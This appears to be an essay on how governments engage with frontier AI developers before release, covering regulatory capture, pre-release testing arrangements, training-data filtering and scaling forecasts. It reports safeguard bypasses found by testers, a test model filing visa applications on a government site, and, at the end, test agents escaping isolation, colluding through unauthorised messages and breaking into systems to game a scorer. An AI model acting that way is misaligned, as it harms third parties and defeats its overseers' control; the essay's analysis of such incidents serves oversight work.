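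In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) listed 27 mechanisms of capture and found 249 instances of them in 100 news articles. They call the situation an emergency, but also say that their study does not measure how far capture occurs. News articles are much better evidence of what companies tried to do than of whether they succeeded.

### Testers who need an invitation

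Government testing of AI models is closer to early engagement than lobbying is, and the testers clearly depend on the industry. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) points out that developers decide who gets access to their models and in what form. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) found that most outside evaluators can only send a model questions and read its answers. Some government institutes have seen more, including internal documents. The evaluators rely on the companies' goodwill for access and sometimes for money.

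An AI company that dislikes a finding can refuse the next test. In September 2026, Kelly reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that the two companies might not let Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, test their new models. It was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model. The report does not show that either company was punishing the institute, or that the institute has ever softened a finding to keep its access. But unlike an ONR inspector, who has legal powers over a site, a tester that needs a company's permission each time has a reason to avoid offending it.

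The same month, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to place independent evaluators inside their companies with access similar to an employee's. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) report in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* that disputes over publishing the results had already begun. They argue that companies still control the terms of such work, though some of these researchers work for evaluation organisations that would gain from a different system. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) supports this level of access, but warns that evaluators may soften their findings if they want more work from the developer or grow close to its staff. The FDA's working group had the problem of closeness even though Biogen was not paying it for a favourable answer.

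Testers can also lose their independence to politicians. In November 2026 PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026) reported that officials at the American testing centre, which it calls the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, had recently been told to report informally to a White House office. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported that the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. Political influence is different from capture by industry, but without published research, outsiders find it harder to check whether the centre is too close to developers.

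Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that critics have attacked some private evaluators for close ties to effective altruism, a movement in which many people consider advanced AI extremely dangerous. Even an evaluator that is independent of developers can have strong expectations about what it will find.

### Which safeguards have evidence behind them?

If one group of officials advises a developer and another decides on its application, the group that decides has less invested in the advice. The aducanumab case supports this separation, because Dunn took part in the joint work and also ran the office that approved the drug. But the FDA's statisticians, senior experts and outside advisers who had stayed out of the working group objected, and the agency approved the drug anyway. Separation would have helped more if one of these groups had made the decision, or if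 the FDA had been required to answer the objections in public before approving the drug.

Separating advisers from decision-makers also makes it easier for information to get lost. The FAA split its work on the 737 MAX between two groups, and one of them did not learn what the other knew about the flight-control software. Decision-makers need a full account of what the advisers heard.

A published record of contacts would provide some of that account. It would also have let outsiders see the FDA's collaboration with Biogen as it happened, instead of waiting for Congress to reconstruct it. It is less clear that publication changes how officials behave. Most of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed doubted that transparency rules alone would do much to limit industry influence, though one cited American lobbying and foreign-agent laws as examples that work. Developers may also say less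 if competitors can read the record, but a regulator could publish dates, participants and topics immediately and hold back technical details.

Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite proposed a stronger check in their 1992 book *Responsive Regulation*. They would give a public-interest group the same information as the regulator, a seat in its negotiations with the company, and the same right to take the company to court. Two cases suggest that this could help. Public Citizen's complaint led to the FDA's internal review, but the group wrote only after the advisers had met, when the joint work was largely over. With a seat in the working group, it could have objected more than a year earlier. A pilots' union warned about gases from the 787's battery years before Boeing fitted a duct to vent them. Such groups would need technical staff and a duty to protect trade secrets. Regular meetings could also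 lead them, like the officials, to share the company's outlook.

These cases offer less support for limits on job moves, since neither the aducanumab investigation nor the 737 MAX inquiry mainly concerned officials who later joined the company. Wei and colleagues recommend stricter ethics rules for people leaving government, but did not test them. They also warn that governments need people who know the industry. A long ban on working for developers could deter the engineers a regulator most needs, unless the regulator pays them well enough to stay.

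For AI, the most direct remedy is to make testing a legal duty, so that access no longer depends on the developer's goodwill. An Illinois law of July 2026 requires large frontier developers to be independently audited every year from 2028. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists further proposals, including public or pooled funding, a regulator that assigns auditors in rotation, and a legal right to publish critical findings. The Federation of American Scientists, in *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), proposes a separate body to accredit and fund evaluators. These ideas address known weaknesses but are largely untried in frontier AI. Rotation would limit friendships between auditors and developers, but each new auditor would have to learn the system from the start.

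### The cost of keeping a distance

A regulator could avoid most of these risks by refusing to meet developers before they apply, but it might then learn about faults only after an accident, as the FAA's training group did with the 737 MAX. That group might have learned sooner if it had talked more with Boeing's engineers. Reiss (2012) argues that close ties between regulators and industry can serve the public, and that when they do is an empirical question.

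Nobody has a good estimate of how many mistakes regulators make by keeping their distance from developers compared with working closely with them, but the two dangers call for different measures. A regulator that keeps its distance misses facts, but the FDA could have learned about aducanumab without the worst features of its review: missing records, a shared document and a late role for the statisticians.

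The FDA's critics in Congress asked it to record every substantive contact with companies and to set rules for joint briefing documents. They did not ask it to stop meeting companies early. The agency's own reviewers went slightly further on joint documents, recommending that the FDA use one only when its offices agree about the data.

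## What contact do governments have with frontier AI developers before release?

A developer can release a frontier model in the United States, Britain or the European Union without a licence. Governments there see models before release mainly because developers agree to show them, though some laws require developers to send documents. The table shows the main arrangements in early December 2026.

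| Arrangement | When government first sees the model | What it can require | Known changes to models or safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI agreements (US) | Before release, sometimes as an unfinished version | Nothing | Security fixes |
| June 2026 executive order (US) | During development if the developer asks, or up to 30 days before the first outside partners | Nothing | None published |
| Export controls (US) | No set time; in June 2026, after release | An end to access for foreign nationals | A new safeguard on one model |
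| AI Security Institute (Britain) | Before release, if the developer agrees | Nothing | Stronger safeguards |
| AI Act (EU) | A notice about computing power, possibly before training ends, then a report at release | Documents at first; changes or withdrawal once the model is on the market | None published |
| California's SB 53 | At release, apart from summaries of risks from internal use | Published documents and incident reports | None published |

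### CAISI's agreements

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, has testing agreements with five developers. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first ones in 2024 and have since renegotiated them. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed in May 2026. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of leading models that were not yet public. The announcement does not give the number of pre-release evaluations.

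Developers often give CAISI a version of the model with its safeguards reduced or removed. A finished model normally refuses to help with a cyberattack, so testers need a version that complies to find out how much damage the model could do if someone got past its refusals. Specialists from other agencies can join the tests, and some of the work can take place in classified settings, where officials can ask about weapons without revealing what they know.

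CAISI has not published how long before release it receives a model. Some outside testers get access before the model is finished. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), OpenAI gave assessors early checkpoints of GPT-5 Thinking (copies saved during development) as well as the versions it was considering for launch. Testing an early copy leaves more time to fix problems, but the developer may keep training the model, so testers have to check the final version too. Assessors who worked under a confidentiality agreement before release needed OpenAI's approval to publish.

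Developers have reported some repairs prompted by government tests. In September 2025, OpenAI reported that CAISI had found two security weaknesses in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user, and that the company had fixed them within one business day. Anthropic reported that month that it had restructured part of its safeguards after tests by CAISI and its British counterpart. Both companies chose what to disclose and wanted to present the partnership well, but their examples are specific enough to show that government testers can find faults a developer has missed. The repairs concerned the protections around the models. No published example seems to show a CAISI test leading a developer to retrain a model from an earlier stage or cancel a release.

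### The order of June 2026

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI and cybersecurity, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It gave agencies 60 days to create classified tests of how well AI models can carry out advanced cyber operations, and to set the threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence and the security of military networks, decides which models meet the threshold.

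The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework with developers. Under it, a developer can ask the government whether a model still under development is likely to be covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", and can work with officials to choose those partners.

The 30 days are counted back from the first release to partners, which may come well before the public launch. If a developer plans to give a model to selected banks and power companies on 1 March and to everyone else on 1 April, the government could have it from 30 January, about two months before the public.

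The American arrangement closest to pre-licensing engagement is the right to ask about an unfinished model, but the answer only settles whether the order covers that model. The order doesn't provide for advice on how to train the model or what safety evidence to collect, the kind of guidance a device maker gets from a Pre-Submission. It also deals only with cyber capabilities, so being able to help someone make a biological weapon would not bring a model under the order.

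The 30-day period is mainly a chance to secure existing systems rather than to change the model. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that a senior official told Politico in September that the government reviews new models first to make sure American systems are secure before it shares the models with partners. If a new model is good at finding holes in software, the government and its partners can use it to find and close them before attackers have anything as capable. This is a sensible use of a month, and it works even if the developer doesn't change the model.

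The 30-day period was a compromise. An earlier draft allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Trump withdrew an earlier version over concerns that it could make American companies less competitive, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*. The FDA allows itself 70 days to answer written questions about a medical device, so 30 days is not long for testing a frontier model and fixing any problems found.

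### A framework that outsiders cannot read

The Trump administration finished its voluntary AI testing framework by 3 August and arranged to discuss it with companies the next day, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Wang (2026) reported in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* that the administration did not release the document, the measures it would use, or a starting date. The administration had still not published the framework on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

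Keeping the tests secret makes sense because published questions could end up in a model's training data and inflate its score, and might also show attackers what the NSA considers dangerous. The government could still publish the procedure, including how a developer applies, how long each step takes and how to challenge a decision, without revealing any test questions.

Secrecy also favours the companies that have already seen the framework. Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that a coalition of groups from the left and right asked the White House to publish it, and that developers of open-source models were largely left out of the preview. A check before release matters most for these models, because nobody can recall their weights once they are public.

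The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA director both sets the threshold and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside can catch a mistake. It also points out that there are no public criteria for becoming a trusted partner. It proposes that federally funded research centres, which do not depend on developers for money, assess the models while the agencies keep the final decision. This would take extra time, and the 30-day limit leaves little of it.

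It is unclear whether anyone has used the framework. In September the official who spoke to Politico said that American review before a model is shared with partners was "our policy with every new frontier model that comes out". By then Anthropic had released its Mythos 5.1 model only to a set of American organisations and was coordinating with the government to let in more partners. This follows the order's sequence of government first, chosen partners next and others later. But the administration was already deciding who could use new models in June and July, before the framework existed, so the sequence alone doesn't prove that Anthropic used the framework.

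### How voluntary is it?

The order expressly does not authorise "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new AI models. Ten days after Trump signed it, the Commerce Department stopped foreigners from using two such models.

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 has strong safeguards and was meant for general use, while Mythos 5 has fewer and went only to a few trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5*, the government then learned that researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. On 12 June the Commerce Department issued an export control directive suspending access for foreign nationals. Anthropic turned both models off for all customers, probably because it had no quick way to check every user's nationality. The law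 firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5*, called the directive the first known American use of export controls of this kind.

Anthropic and the administration disagreed about how serious the weakness was. Anthropic called it narrow and complained that it had not received detailed written support for the government's position. The administration blamed the company's "recklessness". Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reported that five other companies testing the release had also found a way around the safeguards.

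Anthropic then trained a new classifier, a program that screens requests and blocks dangerous ones, and set Fable 5 to pass blocked requests to an older model. According to Anthropic, cited in Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, CAISI researchers tested the new safeguards and called them "extraordinarily strong". The classifier also blocks harmless programming requests more often than before. The government first let American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure use Mythos 5 again. On 30 June it lifted the controls on both models (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*).

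This is the clearest documented case of a government causing a change to a frontier model's safeguards. The change came after release and under compulsion, in response to evidence from a private company. Anthropic already had a testing agreement with CAISI, but it did not prevent the dispute.

The order and the export controls are legally compatible. The order's ban on licensing limits only what officials may do under the section that contains it. A later section preserves all the powers agencies already have under other laws, including the Commerce Department's power over exports. A developer that declines to join the framework therefore breaks no rule, but it remains subject to the department's export powers, which the framework doesn't change.

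The administration has also relied on requests. In July, *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a CNBC report, said officials had asked OpenAI to restrict its release of GPT-5.6. Two people familiar with the matter told CNBC that the White House was now dictating which companies could use the newest models, a choice that Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made themselves. A White House official replied that the White House does not approve private companies' releases. But Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had written when the controls on Fable 5 ended that officials had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve" the model, according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

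The law firm Ropes & Gray called the June order "voluntary in form" in *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), and I think that describes the whole arrangement fairly. Avoiding delay would not be enough to persuade a company to take part, since the government's review can last 30 days and Anthropic's models were restricted for 18. But a review can run while the company is still preparing its launch, whereas the suspension cut off customers who were already using the models. A company also has other business with the government, and may not want to risk the consequences of refusing.

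In one respect this is harder on developers than a licence. A reactor company can read the principles that British inspectors apply and gets their objections in writing, but there was no published standard to show Anthropic when a weakness in a model justifies export controls. Early talks are much less useful to a developer if nobody can tell it in advance what would lead the government to intervene.

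### Incidents during testing

The administration set up a further channel in the autumn. On 29 September it announced another executive order and an accord with industry, which the vice president presented as an alternative to regulation (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). Six frontier developers are part of the accord, and a new White House task force, the Super Intelligence Force, is to carry it out. Its head, Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, may let the companies set up their own body to write safety and security standards (Daws, 2026, *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*). The force started work in October with a 120-day deadline (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*), so its first results should come in early 2027.

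On 8 October Anthropic told the State Department that a model it was testing had submitted 19 visa applications through a public form on the department's website in August, and one in May. Officials had not processed any of them, and the model had not broken into any of the department's systems. The next day the task force made its first demand, declaring that AI companies must report and remedy security incidents involving their models (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026, *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*). It called this a national security obligation but did not name any penalty or means of enforcement, according to Aydogan (2026), in *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*.

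An AI model connected to the internet can affect outsiders while its developer is still testing it, whereas reactors and aircraft seldom do so before a regulator has let them operate. A review that begins 30 days before release may start too late to prevent such effects. Incident reports can reach officials before then, but only after something has gone wrong. The State Department heard about the May application more than four months later.

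American states have added further duties. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, and to publish a report on each new frontier model by the time they release it. They must also report serious incidents to the state's emergency office and send it summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. The summaries could alert the state to a danger before a model's public release, but the state cannot delay that release, and its main sanction is a fine. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) argues that California's choices in carrying out the act will affect AI governance across the United States and abroad. New York has passed a similar law, and Illinois goes further by requiring yearly audits.

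### Britain's AI Security Institute

The British government set up its AI testing body in 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute (AISI) in February 2025. AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* gives its mission as equipping governments with an empirical understanding of how safe these systems are. Leading developers have voluntarily let AISI test models before release, but it cannot require them to hand over a model, delay a launch or fix a problem.

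AISI now publishes more than CAISI does. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, which drew on two years of tests, found that the best models could complete apprentice-level cybersecurity tasks about half the time, up from about a tenth in early 2024. AISI's testers got around the safeguards of every system they examined, though some newer models took them much longer. These results cover the field as a whole and don't show whether a particular company fixed a particular fault.

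In September 2025 OpenAI credited AISI with more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in its safeguards against biological misuse, and said that some had led to engineering fixes. OpenAI gave AISI deeper access than ordinary customers have, so testers could find a fault, wait for a repair and then check whether the repair worked, much as ONR does before it closes an observation.

In September 2026 AISI lost some of this access because the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with it until the US government had tested them. Anthropic did not give AISI Mythos 5.1. The request is a better explanation for the refusals Kelly reported that month than a quarrel over findings. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna had come out on 22 September, two days before the request became public. AISI could still examine the released versions, but too late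 for its advice to affect the launch.

The administration had withdrawn the request by 11 October, according to a Telegraph story in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), though neither company nor the White House immediately confirmed this. American developers may now show AISI their models early again, but the episode showed that another government can cut off AISI's access with a request. AISI has no power over foreign developers comparable to that of ONR, the British nuclear regulator, which any company must eventually satisfy if it wants to build a reactor in Britain, wherever the company is based.

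AISI has also begun to advise on earlier stages. According to *AISI outlines priorities to tackle frontier AI evaluation gaps* (Daws, 2026), it published technical guidance in October on gaps that appear while developers train and evaluate frontier models. Developers can use this guidance before they have a finished model to submit. But it is general, like a regulator's published principles, and doesn't involve AISI in decisions about any one model.

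### The European Union

European law gives a government the earliest formal notice. Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to carry systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm, if its training uses more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold or learning that it will. Developers usually know before training ends that they will reach it, because they reserve computing power well in advance, as stated in the Act's preamble. A developer may argue in its notice that the model poses no systemic risk despite meeting the threshold.

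The Commission learns from the notice that a large model is coming, but little about what it will be able to do. Developers provide more detail if they sign a voluntary code of practice, which the Commission published in July 2025 as one way to show compliance. A signatory must complete its safety framework, a document on how it assesses and limits severe risks, within four weeks of the notice, and then give the Commission a copy. It must normally send a report on the specific model by the time it puts the model on the market. The Commission therefore sees a general plan some time before release and the evidence about the model around the time of release. The code doesn't provide for the Commission to comment in between, whereas the British regulators comment during a preliminary design review.

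The Commission's enforcement powers over these models took effect on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents and test a model, with access to its inner workings if necessary. It can require a developer to reduce a systemic risk, and can restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can also fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers are far stronger than CAISI's or AISI's, but they are designed for models on the market. The Commission has not published any case in which a notice or a report led a developer to change a model.

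Lawyers dispute whether the Commission can act on what happens before release. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, but not "testing in real world conditions". Suppose a model under test had filled in forms on a European government's website, as an Anthropic model did on an American one. The developer could argue that the test was internal, that the model reached the website by accident, and that the exemption was written for this kind of work. The Commission could answer that a test which sends applications to a real government office takes place in the real world, whatever the developer intended.

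The first reading protects ordinary research, since a developer could hardly experiment if every unfinished model had to meet the standards for a finished one. But the Commission would have only a notice and some documents until launch, even if the model had already caused harm. The second reading would let the Commission step in during development, but only after an incident. Developers would have no way to ask for advice on an unfinished model under either reading.

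### Do developers act on what testers find?

The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (November 2026) is the fullest count of responses so far. It covers 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026, containing 1,120 separate findings about frontier models. The researchers classed 211 findings as adverse, meaning that they concerned an identifiable model or developer and might point to a credible safety hazard under developers' own safety frameworks, and 179 met their criteria for significant risk.

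For 154 of the 179 (86%), they found no specific and proportionate response from the company on public record. To count, a response had to be a particular measure, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a limit on access, and the company had to link it explicitly to the finding. Some government policy response followed 40 of the 211 adverse findings, and only one of those involved binding action.

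These figures probably understate how often companies fix faults. A company may repair a fault quietly to avoid advertising it or crediting an outsider. The study also covers only published findings, while much of what CAISI and AISI find before release stays confidential. Companies have the most reason to act on those private findings, because a repair before launch is cheaper and spares them embarrassment. The true response rate could be well above 14%, but nobody outside the companies and the institutes can check.

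The Belfer Center's researchers recommend formal procedures for responding to findings, fixing faults and verifying the fixes, modelled on oversight in other industries. ONR already has such procedures for British reactor designs, with published observations, resolution plans and closure letters. An AI testing body could withhold the details of a weakness until the developer had fixed it, but still publish the date and severity of each finding and whether a second test had confirmed the fix.

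## When do a model's capabilities become fixed, and can they be foreseen?

An AI developer makes decisions that affect a model's capabilities from the time it chooses training data until after release, and some of these decisions are much easier to reverse than others. There is no equivalent of the date on which a reactor company freezes its design for inspectors.

### What each decision settles

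| Decision | What it mainly affects | How easily the developer can reverse it |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Which facts and skills the model can learn | It can add material later, but struggles to remove what the model has learned |
| Model size and amount of training | General ability | It has to train another model to get a different size |
| Pretraining | Knowledge, and skills that later training can draw out | It can go back to a saved copy, but loses all the work since |
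| Reinforcement learning (practice on scored tasks) | Skill at long tasks, and habits such as persistence or cheating | It can return to the pretrained model and repeat this stage |
| Safeguards | Which requests the system answers | It can change them within days on a service it runs, but not on weights that people have downloaded |
| Tools and agent software | What the model can look up and act on | It can withdraw its own at once, but users of downloaded weights can add others |

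Pretraining probably determines more of a model's capabilities than any other stage, because later training largely draws out abilities the model already has. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) concludes from earlier research that a capability is extremely hard to remove once the pretrained model has it. A developer can train the model to refuse questions about weapons, but the knowledge stays in the weights and people keep finding ways to extract it.

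Even so, the end of pretraining is not a design freeze, because a model's capabilities can still change. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) reports that further training can shift a model's scores substantially without more pretraining, and that models that used similar amounts of computing power vary widely. A developer can also train several versions of one pretrained model. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes training one version for capability and another for safety, then training the final model to learn from both, so an inspector who had seen only the pretrained model would not have known what the final one could do.

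Release doesn't fix a model's capabilities either. *Why we should regulate AI before development*, an essay from the think tank Centre for Future Generations, points out that as little as $200 of extra training can remove a model's safeguards. It adds that software built around a model can give it new and dangerous abilities. A developer can freeze the weights for a test, much as the FAA would examine a fixed version of learned aircraft software, but a model with the same weights can do more when it has a search engine, more time to work, or other agents to work with.

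### Removing knowledge before training

Developers choose training data early, and experiments suggest that the choice can have lasting effects. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest open experiment of this kind, which tested whether a model trained without material on dangerous biology would continue to lack that knowledge. The researchers came from the research group EleutherAI, Britain's AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford.

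The researchers trained several models from scratch. Each had 6.9 billion parameters, or weights, and was trained on 550 billion tokens, the fragments of text that a model learns to predict. One model was trained on unfiltered text. For the others, a program searched every document for terms taken from about 24,000 documents on biology relevant to biological weapons. The researchers removed every document that contained at least two of these terms, about 8% of the pretraining documents. In a milder version, a small AI classifier rechecked the flagged documents from the final part of training and restored nearly half of them. Filtering used less than 1% as much computing power as training.

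The researchers tested the models with multiple-choice questions about biology related to weapons, such as laboratory techniques for modifying viruses, rather than on actual weapons work. A model could score 46% by always choosing the longest of the four answers, so the researchers dropped questions that other models could answer from the choices alone, and added a harder test in which the model could not compare the choices. On the harder test, the filtered models did about as well as guessing. Their scores on tests of general knowledge, reading and common sense did not measurably drop.

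O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the missing knowledge by retraining the models on about 300 million tokens of the relevant biology. They ran this for up to 10,000 steps, each of which is one round of adjustments to the weights. Safeguards that developers add after pretraining usually fail within a few hundred steps. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much retraining as the best of these safeguards. Retraining on ordinary encyclopedia text also failed to restore the knowledge, though it quickly undid a leading safeguard called circuit breaking.

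In absolute terms this protection is modest, because the whole attack took about 17 hours on two chips and an attacker could keep going. O'Brien and colleagues think finding good material to retrain on would be the bigger obstacle. The public set of documents and questions they used cost more than $200,000 to make and covers only fairly harmless biology.

Filtering failed when the researchers supplied the missing information at the time of use. They wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers and gave the models each summary with its question. The filtered models answered well, so a filtered model with a search tool could probably do the same with whatever it found. Circuit breaking, which disrupts the way a model processes dangerous topics, prevented the models from using the summaries this way. But no defence worked when the researchers both retrained the models and supplied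 the text.

This weakness is useful when the developer runs the model as a service, because the developer could keep the biology information it removed in a separate database and give only vetted scientists access to it. Leaving knowledge out is therefore easier to reverse than putting it in, which is a reason to leave it out when in doubt.

O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts found in a small share of documents, but works poorly for general tendencies such as abusive language or a willingness to help with harmful requests. If so, filtering would probably do little to stop a model from learning to hack, since much of that skill comes from ordinary programming, which developers want their models to learn.

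### Filtering since 2025

Removing a whole document also discards its harmless parts. Rathi and Radford removed individual tokens instead. They used medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject and tried to keep biology, a neighbouring subject, intact. Their models ranged from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters.

Removing tokens left the largest model able to predict medical text only as well as an ordinary model trained with less than one 7,000th of the computing power. When whole documents were removed instead, the figure was about one 30th. The filtered model did about as well as guessing on two sets of medical exam questions, with no noticeable loss in other subjects. Both kinds of filtering worked better on larger models. This is encouraging, but the largest model tested was tiny by 2026 standards, and nobody has published a comparable experiment on a frontier model.

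Rathi and Radford found that their filtered models learned to refuse medical questions better than the unfiltered one did. Filtering could instead have made the models harder to control, because a model may need to recognise a dangerous subject to refuse questions about it.

Most leading developers do some basic filtering of their training data, but outsiders can't judge how well it works. O'Brien and colleagues reviewed developers' public statements in 2025 and found no precise details of what each company had removed, how much, or how it had checked the result. *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes removing personal data and sexual content, and leaves detection tailored to individual harms to future work. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of safety methods, notes that filtering needs large datasets, a lot of computing power and access to the training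 process. Only the developer of a frontier model has all three, so an outside body that wanted such filtering would have to persuade or require the developer to do it before pretraining.

### Predicting the result of a training run

To decide what to filter, a developer would like to know what the finished model will be able to do. Developers already forecast one property of a model with scaling laws, which are formulas fitted to many small training runs and then extended to larger ones. The best known comes from *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022):

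L(N, D) = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

L is the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the next token. N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain however large N and D became, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The other two terms shrink as N and D grow.

*Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) found that the original estimates of the constants fitted the data poorly, and re-estimated them as E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, α = 0.3478, B = 2085.43 and β = 0.3658. With these constants, a developer makes the best use of its computing power by training on about 20 tokens per parameter. For a model with 1 billion parameters and 20 billion tokens, the formula gives a loss of 1.817 + 0.357 + 0.356 = 2.530.

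The table extends the calculation to larger models. To make the loss easier to interpret, the last column converts it into the number of equally likely options that would give the same uncertainty about the next token.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Computing power | Predicted loss | Equally likely next tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 20 billion | 1 | 2.53 | 12.6 |
| 10 billion | 200 billion | 100 | 2.13 | 8.4 |
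| 100 billion | 2 trillion | 10,000 | 1.96 | 7.1 |

The second hundredfold increase in computing power brings less than half the improvement of the first. The bottom row is also less certain, because the largest models behind the formula had little more than 16 billion parameters. Still, this kind of forecast has held up well. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) confirmed the 2022 advice on model size and data after testing it under various changes to the analysis.

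A regulator that knew only the planned size of a model and of its training data could therefore make a reasonable estimate of the model's loss before training began. But the regulator could not tell from a loss of 1.96 whether the model could plan a cyberattack.

### Why skills are harder to predict than loss

Loss is an average over a huge number of predictions about all kinds of text, so a sudden gain in one skill barely affects it. Many skills also require a series of correct steps. Suppose a model must get all ten steps of a task right. If its success rate on each step rises from 80% to 95%, its chance of completing the task rises from 11% to 60%. Someone who counted only completed tasks would see a sudden jump, although the model had improved gradually.

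Measuring the individual steps would remove the surprise in this example, but not in every case. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, cite research in which the jumps remained whichever measure was used. They also re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18 (39%). On the others, performance got worse as models grew, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, or showed no clear pattern.

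Small changes to an experiment could also change the pattern. On a test of everyday reasoning, one research team's models improved and declined irregularly, while another team's followed a clean trend. The teams used different model designs and numbers of answer choices. Lourie and colleagues relied on existing results from two projects, so the share of predictable tasks could be quite different elsewhere. Some apparent failures came from testing too narrow a range of models.

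By contrast, *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) found that accuracy on several popular tests follows a simple formula based on the computing power used in pretraining. Both findings can be true, because predictability depends on the task and the setup. A developer that trains a series of similar models can probably forecast their scores on familiar tests. The skills that most worry governments, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, are less familiar and harder to test safely.

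*Prescriptive Scaling* may suit a safety review better. It uses the amount of computing power used in pretraining to estimate a level near the best that models reach after further training, rather than predicting one model's score. A reviewer could use this as a rough ceiling on what a planned model might do. The ceiling would be too low if the developer had found a better training method, or if the danger came from many copies of a model working together, as happened at OpenAI in July 2026.

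### The July 2026 incident

That month OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could exploit software flaws, using weaker safeguards than in its public products. It intended the agents to work separately and without open internet access, but they got around both restrictions. They then broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, where they obtained a limited amount of private data. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), most of the activity came from a research model the company had never planned to release.

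Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, from the evaluation group METR and the safety organisation Redwood Research, spent a total of six days at OpenAI studying the agents' records. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many had been given impossible tasks and were looking for a way to trick the automated scorer. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked. Together, the agents achieved things that Wijk and colleagues think a single agent of similar ability probably could not have. A test of one agent working alone would not have shown what the group could do.

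The company began training the research model and several others by reinforcement learning in May and June. When it later reviewed a training run that had contributed to the model, it found that, as the run went on, agents had more often sent each other unauthorised messages and probed the computers around them for ways to cheat. A team at OpenAI had noticed some of this in late May, but the managers who dealt with a related security problem in early July did not know how significant it was, and the tests resumed.

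A review tied to release, such as the 30-day one in the June 2026 order, could not have prevented the break-in, because OpenAI did not intend to release the model. A review of the training plan might also have missed the problem. OpenAI believes the unauthorised messages were a side effect of training agents to cooperate with permission, and reviewers reading the plan could easily have overlooked that possibility. Someone watching the training run would have had a better chance of noticing the problem.

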